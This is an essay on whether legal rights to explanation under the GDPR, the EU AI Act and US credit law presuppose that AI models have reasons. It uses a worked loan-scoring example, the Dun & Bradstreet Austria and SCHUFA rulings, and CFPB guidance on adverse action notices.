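# Does a legal right to explanation presuppose that the AI has reasons?

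## What can "the reason for a decision" mean?

A right to explanation is a legal right to be told why a decision about oneself came out as it did. The phrase came into wide use with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Taylor (2023) notes in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that lawyers disagree over whether this provision creates a right to explanation. Other laws impose similar duties. American credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they reject an applicant, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a right to explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the practical reach of that right depends on a timetable for high-risk systems that now runs to December 2027. Many of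 the decisions these laws cover rely on the output of a machine-learning model. If a duty to explain is a duty to give reasons, it may seem to assume that the model has reasons.

When a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant asks why, they may want to know which items in the file made the difference, what the decider had in mind, or whether the refusal was right. A full answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

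An input that made a difference to the output is a *factor*. This is the weakest sense of "reason", and it requires no mind, since frost can be the reason a pipe burst. Taylor gives the usual test, which is whether the event would still have occurred without the factor. A factor such as a recent change of address may lower a credit score without making the applicant a worse payer. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, therefore separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", because a model can predict well from proxies. A true answer can also be useless. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, discuss an example in which a bank explains a refusal by saying that "the algorithm outputted a 'no'". They rank this explanation with a parent's "because I said so", though they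 allow that it may be a reason for the refusal.

A *motivating reason* is what the decider had in mind, a consideration in the light of which they decided. It requires an agent who can represent that consideration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most philosophical accounts require the agent at least to believe the consideration, and many also require the agent to see it as counting in favour of the action. The entry adapts the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of someone who turns on a radio simply because they are disposed to, and sees nothing in favour of doing so. Their behaviour may be regular, but it still seems wrong to say that they act for a reason.

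A *justifying reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone notices it or acts on it. Philosophers usually call this a "normative reason". In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) imagines failing to notice that a canal is frozen. He has a reason not to jump in, but it doesn't motivate him. The refused applicant who asks whether the bank was right is asking for justifying reasons. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people subject to such decisions need justifying reasons as well as a description of how the system works.

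Othello's killing of his wife Desdemona in Shakespeare's play, which the encyclopedia entry also discusses, shows how all of these senses differ. He kills her because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Iago's lies and the belief they produced are both factors, since without them she would have lived. Othello's motivating reason is her infidelity, because that is what he broods on; he never deliberates about his own beliefs. She was in fact faithful, so he had no justifying reason, and infidelity would hardly have supplied one. If someone asks for "the reason" he killed her, there is a true answer, a sincere but false answer, or no answer, depending on the sense.

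### The refused loan

The machine in the applicant's case is a *trained model*, a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted using past examples, here old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Given a new applicant's details, it returns a *score*, a single number meant to track how likely the person is to repay. The score leads to a decision only once the bank picks a *cut-off*, the score below which it refuses. Martens and colleagues draw this distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which also contains the business rules that turn predictions into actions. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system and is legally responsible for the decision.

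Suppose the rule is this:

score = 300 + 5 × income in thousands − 4 × debt ratio in percent + 2 × months at address

The bank lends at a score of 320 or above. The applicant earns 32 thousand a year, has a debt ratio of 45 percent and has lived at the same address for 6 months. The score is 300 + 160 − 180 + 12 = 292, which is 28 points short, so the bank refuses the loan.

The formula is invented and deliberately simple, so that readers can check the arithmetic. It stands in for a neural network, which nobody can read this way. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, would class the formula as an "interpretable" model, one that a suitably trained person can in principle understand from the mathematics alone. The formula adds five points for each extra thousand of income, whoever the applicant is. A large network passes its inputs through many layers of nonlinear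 transformations, so the effect of that extra thousand can depend on everything else in the file, and no line of the program states what the effect is.

People who want an explanation of a network's output usually turn to a *post hoc explanation*, an account that a separate step produces after the model has run. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe how one popular method, LIME, would treat a refused applicant they call Steve. LIME builds a simple linear model that also refuses Steve. The explanation, which they call a rationalization, consists of that model's weights on factors such as income and debt. The same network would yield different weights for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can run close to a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

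Whether that verdict is fair depends on *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Suppose the bank's letter cites unstable employment. With this formula, anyone can see that the letter is unfaithful, because employment is not an input. Faithfulness is far harder to check with a network. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, observes that explainable AI has had to prioritize interpretability over completeness and even realism. A reader can understand an explanation and still misunderstand how the network computes.

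The most contentious term is *intentional content*, which is what a state or an output is about, such that it can be true or false of something. Suppose a loan officer sees the 6 in the file and thinks that this person has no settled home. That thought is about the applicant, and it is false if the applicant merely moved across the street. In the formula, the 6 becomes 12 points. The 6 stands for months because the people who designed the form and filled it in use it that way. Philosophers with different theories of content disagree about whether any state inside a trained network is about the applicant in its own right, regardless of what people take it to mean.

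The formula shows that all three of the applicant's figures affected the score, but it gives no other kind of reason for the decision. In Taylor's mortgage example, a lender tells an applicant that a lack of long-term loan history made the difference. That may be true, but the applicant can still wonder why loan history counts. It might be a fair sign of responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it goes along with being well off, which is a much worse basis for a decision. Similarly, the term "2 × months at address" would look the same whether time at an address shows reliability or merely tracks who can afford to stay put. The applicant needs to know which it is to judge whether the rule is fair.

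### Wording and purpose

The question of whether a law on explanations presupposes that the AI has reasons combines two questions that can have different answers. The first is what the law's wording requires the deployer to provide. The second is what the duty to explain is for, and whether anything short of the AI's reasons could fulfil that purpose.

Legal wordings vary a good deal. A Canadian bill of 2022, quoted by Babic and colleagues, would have required the "reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". On its face, the "or" means that a list of factors would be enough. Article 86 of the AI Act, which Górski reproduces, refers to "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and to the main elements of the decision. One can describe a role without attributing a reason to anyone. American credit law does use the word "reasons", but a court cannot tell from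 the word alone whose reasons are meant, or in which sense.

The purposes of explanation vary too. Taylor's list includes letting people check a decision for fairness, helping them get a better outcome next time, and exposing wider social harm. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) draw on the older legal practice of reason-giving, and they count improving the decision itself among its purposes. If reason-giving does improve decisions, it does so because deciders choose more carefully when they know they will have to justify their choice. It is hard to see how a list of factors that software compiles after a model has run could have the same effect on that model.

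A statute's wording can therefore demand more or less than its purpose requires. A statute might require "reasons" only so that applicants can spot a mistake in their file, in which case listing the factors would be enough. Another might require only "information" even though its drafters hoped to hold somebody to account for their motives. Listing the factors would then comply with the statute without achieving what the drafters wanted.

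Legal practice does not quickly settle which purpose governs. Babic and colleagues note that when an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's ruling, it assesses the reasons in the written opinion and not what actually moved the judge, barring something like a bribe. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, extend the point to administrative law, arguing that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters there. They are replying to the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law requires the considerations the decider actually weighed. Both sides use the word "reasons" but disagree about what a citizen is owed.

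### An argument that the rights are empty

With these distinctions in hand it is possible to state an argument that would, if it worked, make explanation rights worthless wherever a neural network does the deciding:

1. A right to an explanation of a decision is a right to the reasons for it.
2. Nothing has reasons unless it has states with intentional content.
3. Neural networks have no states with intentional content.
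4. So a right to an explanation of a network's decision is a right to something that does not exist.

Taylor comes closest to defending this argument. Taylor holds that some purposes of explanation rights require an account of reasons, and doubts that asking an automated system for its reasons is any more coherent than asking a cloud why it rained. A right to explanation may then be "literally impossible". Taylor's argument is more cautious than the four lines above. It relies on the absence of rationality and sentience, where they mention content, and it treats the opacity of complex models as a separate obstacle. Babic and colleagues hold a version of the opening premise, that an effective explanation ought to provide motivating reasons. Because post hoc methods cannot do this, they would give people a right to a justification instead.

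The argument is valid only if "reason" keeps one meaning throughout, and it is easy to read the word in an undemanding sense in the statute and then in a more demanding sense when looking inside the machine. If "reason" means "factor", it is quite plausible that a right to explanation is a right to reasons, but reasons then don't need content. The debt ratio took 180 points off the applicant's score whether or not anything in the computer was about debt. The word could instead mean "justifying reason", and Górski, for one, reads the right to explanation broadly enough to include a legal justification. But a justifying reason, like the ice on Parfit's canal, does not have to be in the network or in anyone's head. Somebody must be able to state it to the applicant, and that could be the bank.

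If "reason" means "motivating reason" throughout, the argument is valid, but its defender must also show that the laws require disclosure of what a decider had in mind, and that the relevant decider is the network, even though the bank chose the cut-off. The claim that networks lack content is also disputed. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) maintains that there are good reasons to view some AI systems as intentional agents.

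Even "motivating reason" has more than one meaning. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a "functional" version that does not require awareness and covers information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. Their motive is practical, as their example of a personnel manager shows. Herbert rates a job applicant among the top three, but the software leaves her off its shortlist. They argue that he cannot sensibly resolve the disagreement unless he can compare the system's reasons with his own. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, answers that a reason explanation assumes a decider with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models do not have, and that "causal explanation" better describes what the technical methods offer. In the functional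 sense, the credit applicant's debt ratio could pass as the scoring system's own motivating reason, and a system would need very little content to have one. The argument for empty rights needs something closer to Graff's sense, both when it interprets the statute and when it describes the machine.

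## What do European data protection and AI laws require to be explained?

The argument for empty rights applies only where a law entitles people to a decider's motivating reasons. In Europe, the first law to check is the GDPR. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, gave an authoritative interpretation of it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about what a company must tell a person who asks how it scored her.

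### The wording of the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data. In the loan example, the bank is both the controller and the deployer. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide certain information without being asked, and Article 15 entitles people to request it. Where a controller uses automated decision-making, all three articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing for the person concerned.

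Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision.

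That list does not include explanation, but the longer list of safeguards in Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". A recital is part of the preamble to an EU law and guides its interpretation, but is not binding by itself.

### Did a right to explanation exist?

This gap between article and recital started an argument among lawyers and philosophers. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. They argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first, which is all that can be given before the system has made a decision.

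Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR gives no right to an explanation of a specific decision. They noted that the European Parliament's draft had put such a right in the binding text, while the final version left it in a non-binding recital, apparently on purpose. They also pointed out that controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, which is usually before any decision. Article 15 uses the same wording, including "envisaged consequences", which refers to future effects. They preferred to call the result a "right to be informed".

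Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. The information has to be meaningful to the recipient, who usually has no technical training, and they argued that it should at least enable the recipient to exercise other rights. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model normally returns the same output for the same input, so a full enough explanation of the system, combined with one person's data, also explains that person's result.

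They are plainly right about the loan formula, because anyone with the formula and the applicant's three figures can calculate the 292 and see where every point came from. The reply is weaker for a large network, because nobody can read one this way.

The two sides disagreed about whether the right existed, but much less about what an explanation would contain. Wachter and colleagues said that an explanation of a specific decision would give "reasons", but their examples, such as the weighting of features and the rules a machine applied to the case, were factors or relations between factors and the output.

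### The ten-euro phone contract

The case that settled the matter began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. The court found that the company had breached Article 15, or had at least failed to explain adequately why it could not supply the information. CK had received a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting".

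If the bank in the loan example wrote that it had given income, debt ratio and time at address equal weighting, the applicant would learn which three inputs it used but not which of them lowered the score. The statement would also be hard to prove false, because the formula's weights of 5, −4 and 2 apply to thousands, percentages and months, and "equal" has no obvious meaning across different units.

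CK's victory was final, but it got her nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, rejected her application on the ground that the company had met its obligation, although the company had supplied no further information since the ruling. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the 2019 decision, that court had to know exactly what the company should hand over, so it appointed an expert. According to the expert, CK should receive at least:

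- the personal data that the company processed to form each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the specific value that the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

For the loan applicant, this would mean the three figures, the formula, and the amounts of 160, −180 and 12 points. The amounts would matter if, for example, the bank treated every stay of less than a year alike.

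The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores computed under the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the company told her. The information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the actual profiling had led to her being treated as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the company's information was factually wrong. It reasoned that the right under Article 15 would be useless if people had no means of checking the information, since any controller could supply incorrect information. In February 2022 it referred a long list of questions to the Court of Justice.

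### Who decided?

The Court of Justice put CK's case on hold until it had ruled on *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. In both cases, one company calculated the score and another turned the customer away. According to *OQ v Land Hessen*, lenders consider the score along with other things, but a low score usually leads to a refusal.

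*Who is making the automated decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that the agency itself came under Article 22 because the lender's decision drew strongly on the agency's score. The Court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a credit score.

The ruling fits better with an undemanding sense of "reason" than with the argument for empty rights. A supporter of that argument could say that if the calculation is the decision, the reasons for the decision must be the reasons for which the software calculated as it did, and perhaps there are none. But the ruling counts calculating the number as a decision if others rely heavily on it, even though nobody has yet considered whether to lend. It would be odd to require an account of the deliberation behind a decision when decisions, so defined, don't need any.

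### What the Court required

In CK's case, the Court of Justice began by comparing the wording in different EU languages. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions stress usefulness, the Romanian relevance, and the Spanish and Polish importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It did the same with "logic", for which the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". In English, "the logic involved" may suggest a mind working something out, whereas "procedure" can describe any set of steps, such as a recipe.

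The Court then reasoned that, for people facing a solely automated decision, the main purpose of the information in Article 15 is to let them use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision. Those rights would not fully protect people who could not "understand the reasons which led to that decision". Drawing on Recital 71, the Court concluded that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and its result.

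The Court's ruling settled the dispute of 2017 and 2018 in favour of a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues were correct that Article 22(3) does not list such a right and that the recital cannot create one. But the Court based the right on the "meaningful information" required by Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had done, and used the recital only to interpret that article. The right therefore covers specific decisions, the part the sceptics had denied.

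The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a way that lets the person understand which of their data the system used. This duty applies even when the system is complicated.

Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This casts doubt on the second item in the expert's list, the formula, but the Court did not go through the list item by item or bar anyone from disclosing a formula. A bank could probably comply by printing the three-term loan formula with a few sentences of explanation. If the bank used a neural network, printing the millions of numbers inside it would not explain anything to the applicant, even though the disclosure would be complete.

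For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that a much simpler explanation could be enough. The company could tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant might learn, for instance, that with a debt ratio of 38 percent instead of 45, the score would have been 320 and the bank would have lent. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

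The Court also dealt with the mismatch between what CK was told and how the company had apparently assessed her. If the company had withheld the profile it really made for the phone operator, she could obtain it through her right of access. The company also had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in the profiling. This makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear and sensible letter that describes a different calculation does not satisfy Article 15, even if everything in it would have been a good ground for refusal. Data protection law differs here from administrative law as Slosser and Olsen understand it, in which only the quality of the justifying reasons counts.

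CK can still check the company's account only to a limited extent. The Court did not hold that she could see other people's scores. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow national law to fix the outcome in advance. The authority or court may therefore be able to compare the explanation with the calculation even when the person concerned cannot.

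### Which reasons does this call for?

The judgment comes closest to requiring motivating reasons when it refers to "the reasons which led to that decision". But factors can also lead to a decision, and the Court's examples of adequate information all concern factors: which data the system used, and what difference other data would have made. The bank can provide both without attributing any thought to its scoring model.

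The official guidelines on automated decisions, which the Court relied on, use a stronger word, "rationale". They advise controllers to find simple ways to tell people about "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching" the decision. A rationale is ordinarily what the decider had in mind or what justifies the decision. But as in the Canadian bill, the "or" lets the controller choose the less demanding option, here the criteria, which can be factors.

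The best argument for reading Article 15 more broadly comes from its purpose. An applicant who knows that a debt ratio of 38 percent would have been enough can check whether the bank had the right figure, but has little with which to contest the rule itself. To argue that a recent move should not count against anyone, they would need the bank's justifying reason for counting it, which the formula does not include. "Principles" could be read to cover that reason, so that the bank would have to disclose its view that people who move often are more likely to miss payments. The judgment does not go that far, and its remark that a counterfactual explanation may suffice is evidence against this reading. Even on the broader reading, it would be the bank's job to state the principle and defend it with evidence about past borrowers, and the model would not need to hold any view about people who move.

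The words "actually applied" rule out justifications that somebody thinks up afterwards, but they don't require the explanation to give motivating reasons. When a person makes the decision, finding out what was actually applied would often mean finding out what they had in mind, whereas for a calculation it means finding out what was calculated.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, even if SCHUFA stretches that condition. Many lenders and employers have a person make the final decision after seeing a score. Article 86 of the AI Act is aimed at such decisions too. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, which Annex III lists. That list includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness, but Article 86 excludes its critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal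 or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

If the person asks, the deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's "role" in how the decision was made and of the decision's "main elements". The article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide this right. The GDPR may already provide it for solely automated decisions, and the directive on platform work may do so for some workers.

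Suppose a loan officer reads the score of 292, looks through the file and refuses the loan. To explain the system's role, the bank could tell the applicant that a model estimates the chance of repayment, that bank policy is to refuse applicants who score below 320, and that officers may depart from the policy. The phrase "main elements" is vaguer. On a very thin reading, the refusal and the size of the loan would be elements, but the bank owes a meaningful explanation of them, and a bare list would hardly be that. If the officer was also worried about a missed payment in the file, it seems natural to count that worry among the main elements, and it would be the officer's motivating reason.

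It is less clear what must be explained if the officer simply follows the score. The score is then the main element of the decision, and the applicant will want to know how it was produced. The word "role" does not obviously cover the model's inner workings. But an officer who always follows the score draws strongly on it, so after SCHUFA the applicant may be able to use the GDPR instead, which gives a right to be told the procedure and principles actually applied.

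The AI Act's definition of an AI system comes closer than Article 86 to crediting machines with reasons. Under this definition, a system has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which can include decisions. But the definition serves to settle which products the Act covers, and engineers speak of software's objectives and inferences without meaning that it believes anything. Under Article 86, the deployer both takes the decision and explains it.

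It is hard to tell whether anyone can use this right yet. The AI omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed much of the Act. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the first three sections of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the delay does not directly affect it, and its own start date of 2 August 2026 has passed.

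The delayed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether the right in Article 86 is available yet. One argument is that it is, because Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists. The other is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 6, one of the delayed rules, gives the second argument some support, because it exempts certain listed systems from the high-risk label. But it does not exempt systems that profile people, so the first, more literal reading still seems somewhat better for credit scoring, though a court could accept either.

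Even if the right is available, the delay weakens it. Chapter III also contains the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them, and the provider's duty to give deployers the information they need to understand the system's output. Without these duties, an applicant may not know there is anything to ask about, and the bank may have little to tell them.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

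In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate omnibus, still under negotiation, that would amend the GDPR. It would turn Article 22's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them. A controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, says this would weaken a key safeguard.

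National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted early on. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. A June version, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists five compromise texts since January and would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR.

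The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. White's summary does not mention Article 22, so it is unclear from the summary whether the early deletion survived.

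Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when Parliament has its own position. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Parliament had no position in late October and that members had tabled more than a thousand amendments. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), a joint draft report from two parliamentary committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft. Until both institutions adopt a final text, Article 22 remains unchanged, and a refused applicant can rely on the Court's reading of Article 15.

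## What counts as a reason in American credit law?

In Europe, a refused applicant has to ask the bank for an explanation under Article 15. An American lender must tell applicants its decision without being asked, within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must send an *adverse action notice* that either states its reasons or explains how to get them. Lenders must also send one when they close an account, worsen its terms or decline to raise a credit limit.

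The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds, and added the notice requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, since 2011.

Unlike the European laws, ECOA uses the word "reasons" for what the lender must provide, so it seems more likely to presuppose a decider that reasons. Regulation B requires the reasons to be "specific" and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The bank in the loan example could not explain its refusal by writing that the applicant scored 292 and needed 320, even though this is true and the score led to the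 refusal. It would have to say what made the score low.

### "Age of automobile"

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rules, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". A lender that used a scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason. If "age of automobile" was a principal reason, for instance, the lender must disclose it even if the applicant can't see how a car's age relates to repaying a loan.

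The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that a short stay is worse than a long one, but the age of a car is harder to interpret, because an old car might suggest that the applicant has little money and a new one might suggest a large car loan.

Most philosophers would require more of a motivating reason than credit law requires of a reason. "Age of automobile" only names a column in a table. It doesn't state a consideration that somebody could act on, as "this applicant's car is twenty years old" does.

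The same rules cover refusals by people. If a loan officer decides, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. If the applicant's score falls into a grey band and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the scoring system and the officer's review. A single notice may therefore list as reasons two items from a formula and two from a person's reading of the file.

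The law seems to require motivating reasons when a loan officer decides, but it doesn't require them from scoring systems. If an officer reads a whole file and refuses credit because of a missed payment, citing income would mislead the applicant, even though the officer reviewed the income figure too. The principal reason therefore depends on what motivated the officer. For scoring systems, the CFPB calls the scored factors "the actual reasons for denial". An old-fashioned scorecard adds up points for each answer on a form and can't consider anything. If the regulation required a scorecard's motivating reasons, no lender using one could ever have complied, and the commentary's detailed instructions for scoring systems would be useless.

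### Principal compared with whom?

The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender with many inputs therefore has to choose among them, and to do that it needs a *baseline*, a comparison case against which to measure what each factor contributed. In the loan formula, only the debt ratio ever subtracts points. If the bank treated "adverse" as meaning "negative", it would have to give the debt ratio as the reason for every refusal and could never cite a low income.

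The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender takes the average number of points that a group of applicants earned on each factor, and picks the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average. The group can be either:

- applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score"
- all applicants

One baseline includes only applicants who narrowly passed, which leaves out the strong ones. The other includes all applicants, even those the lender refused. Neither is the typical successful borrower, which is the comparison many applicants would probably assume.

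The two methods can produce different lists. If people who barely pass tend to have low incomes, a refused applicant's low income will be similar to theirs, and the bank may not cite it. Compared with all applicants, the same income may be the largest shortfall. The CFPB accepts both methods, and any other whose results are "substantially similar to either".

So a lender can lawfully give either of two accounts of the same refusal by the same formula. That would be hard to understand if the law required motivating reasons, since Othello's motive doesn't depend on which other husbands we compare him with. It makes sense if the law requires factors, because "why did I fail when they barely passed?" and "what is weak about my application?" are different questions about the same arithmetic.

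Both methods require a separate score for each factor. A scorecard provides these scores, but a neural network has no separate points for each input until someone calculates them with a further method. The law firm Skadden (2024) observes that this commentary has not changed materially in more than 20 years and does not account for AI models. A lender could treat the shares that a post hoc method assigns to the inputs as factor scores, which seems a reasonable reading of the commentary. But different methods can assign different shares, and the commentary gives no guidance on choosing among them.

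### What the notice is supposed to achieve

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects what Congress and the courts wrote about the purpose of the notice. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court described "twin goals of consumer protection and education". The notice protects consumers because creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. As for education, according to a 1976 Senate report, applicants would learn why a lender had refused them and be able to correct the mistake if it had acted on wrong or inadequate information. Applicants could also try to improve their credit standing.

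A list of factors helps applicants most with catching large errors. Someone who has lived in the same house for six years and sees "length of residence" on the list has good grounds to suspect the lender has the wrong figure. But the lender doesn't have to print the figure it used, so an applicant whose debt ratio was recorded wrong by a few points may never notice.

The list is less useful for planning. A loan applicant who reads "debt ratio" learns what to improve but not by how much. An American bank does not have to add a counterfactual explanation of the kind the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, so the applicant may never learn that a ratio of 38 percent would have been enough.

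The duty to explain a refusal can deter a loan officer from discriminating. An officer who refuses a woman because of her sex must either write that down or lie, and both are risky. A formula can't be deterred, but the duty can influence the people who choose its inputs. A bank might drop a variable for pawnshop visits if it would be embarrassed to cite them in a letter. Because the lender has to sign the explanation, the duty can improve decisions even when the explanation is only a list of factors.

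This works much less well for a neutral-looking input that stands in for a protected characteristic. Each applicant sees only one letter, but would have to compare many applicants to discover that "length of residence" mostly lowers the scores of one ethnic group.

### The factors behind a credit score

Many lenders buy credit scores from other companies. A lender that uses such a score in refusing someone must also comply with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which requires it to disclose the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if one is the number of inquiries about the person's credit report. Employers and landlords who take adverse action using such a score have the same duty.

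In a second circular, the CFPB (2024) quotes the statutory definition of key factors as "all relevant elements or reasons adversely affecting the credit score", listed in order of their effect on it. Congress here treats "reasons" as more or less interchangeable with "elements" and plainly uses the word to mean factors that affect the score.

A lender does not meet its duty under ECOA just by disclosing the key factors, because they explain the score rather than the refusal. Suppose a bank refuses someone with a fairly good credit score because their income is too low for the loan. The key factors might include several recent inquiries, which lowered the score but had little to do with the refusal. An applicant who saw only this list could spend a year avoiding new inquiries when the problem was their income.

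### The circulars on complex models

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB concluded that lenders must state the specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders may not use an algorithm that prevents them from stating the reasons, and a creditor's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence.

In an endnote, the CFPB warned that post hoc explanations only approximate the model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". If a method like LIME ranks debt as the most important factor, the lender needs an independent way to check that this ranking is faithful to the model, and with a large network there may not be a good one. The CFPB did not rule out such methods.

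The CFPB worried that lenders might be unable to find a black-box model's reasons, but it never suggested that the model might have none. On its view, a lender that could reliably trace which inputs lowered the score would have everything it needed to comply. The argument for empty rights implies instead that a lender using a neural network could not comply, however well it understood the network.

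The second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Ticking the nearest box does not comply if the box doesn't describe the factor the lender used. For example, if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably not comply, even if the lender believed the profession mattered because of future earnings.

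This example goes against the ordinary use of "reason". A banker asked why a profession should count would naturally talk about future earnings, but the CFPB wanted the lender to name the input itself. Its motive was sensible, since a lender can give a respectable rationale for using almost any input, and an applicant who reads about projected income will not suspect that their job title was the problem. A notice that gave both the input and the rationale would be better still, but Regulation B doesn't require both.

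The circular applied the same standard to spending data. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to identify the type of shop or goods, because "purchasing history" is too vague. The CFPB added that precision is especially important because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, so neither is in force (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, reports that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day, including these two, without criticising the content of any of them (NCLC 2025). The CFPB said it did so because it now opposes guidance that adds to the burden of compliance and because it is cutting back its own enforcement.

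The withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary. The circulars had never bound lenders, and NCLC argues that courts can still adopt their reasoning. This argument is persuasive for the main conclusion of Circular 2022-03, because the commentary requires an accurate description of the factors scored and makes no exception for technology that is hard to understand. How specific a notice must be is more open to dispute. The CFPB wrote only that phrases such as "purchasing history" would "likely" be insufficient, and a court could set a different standard.

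### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

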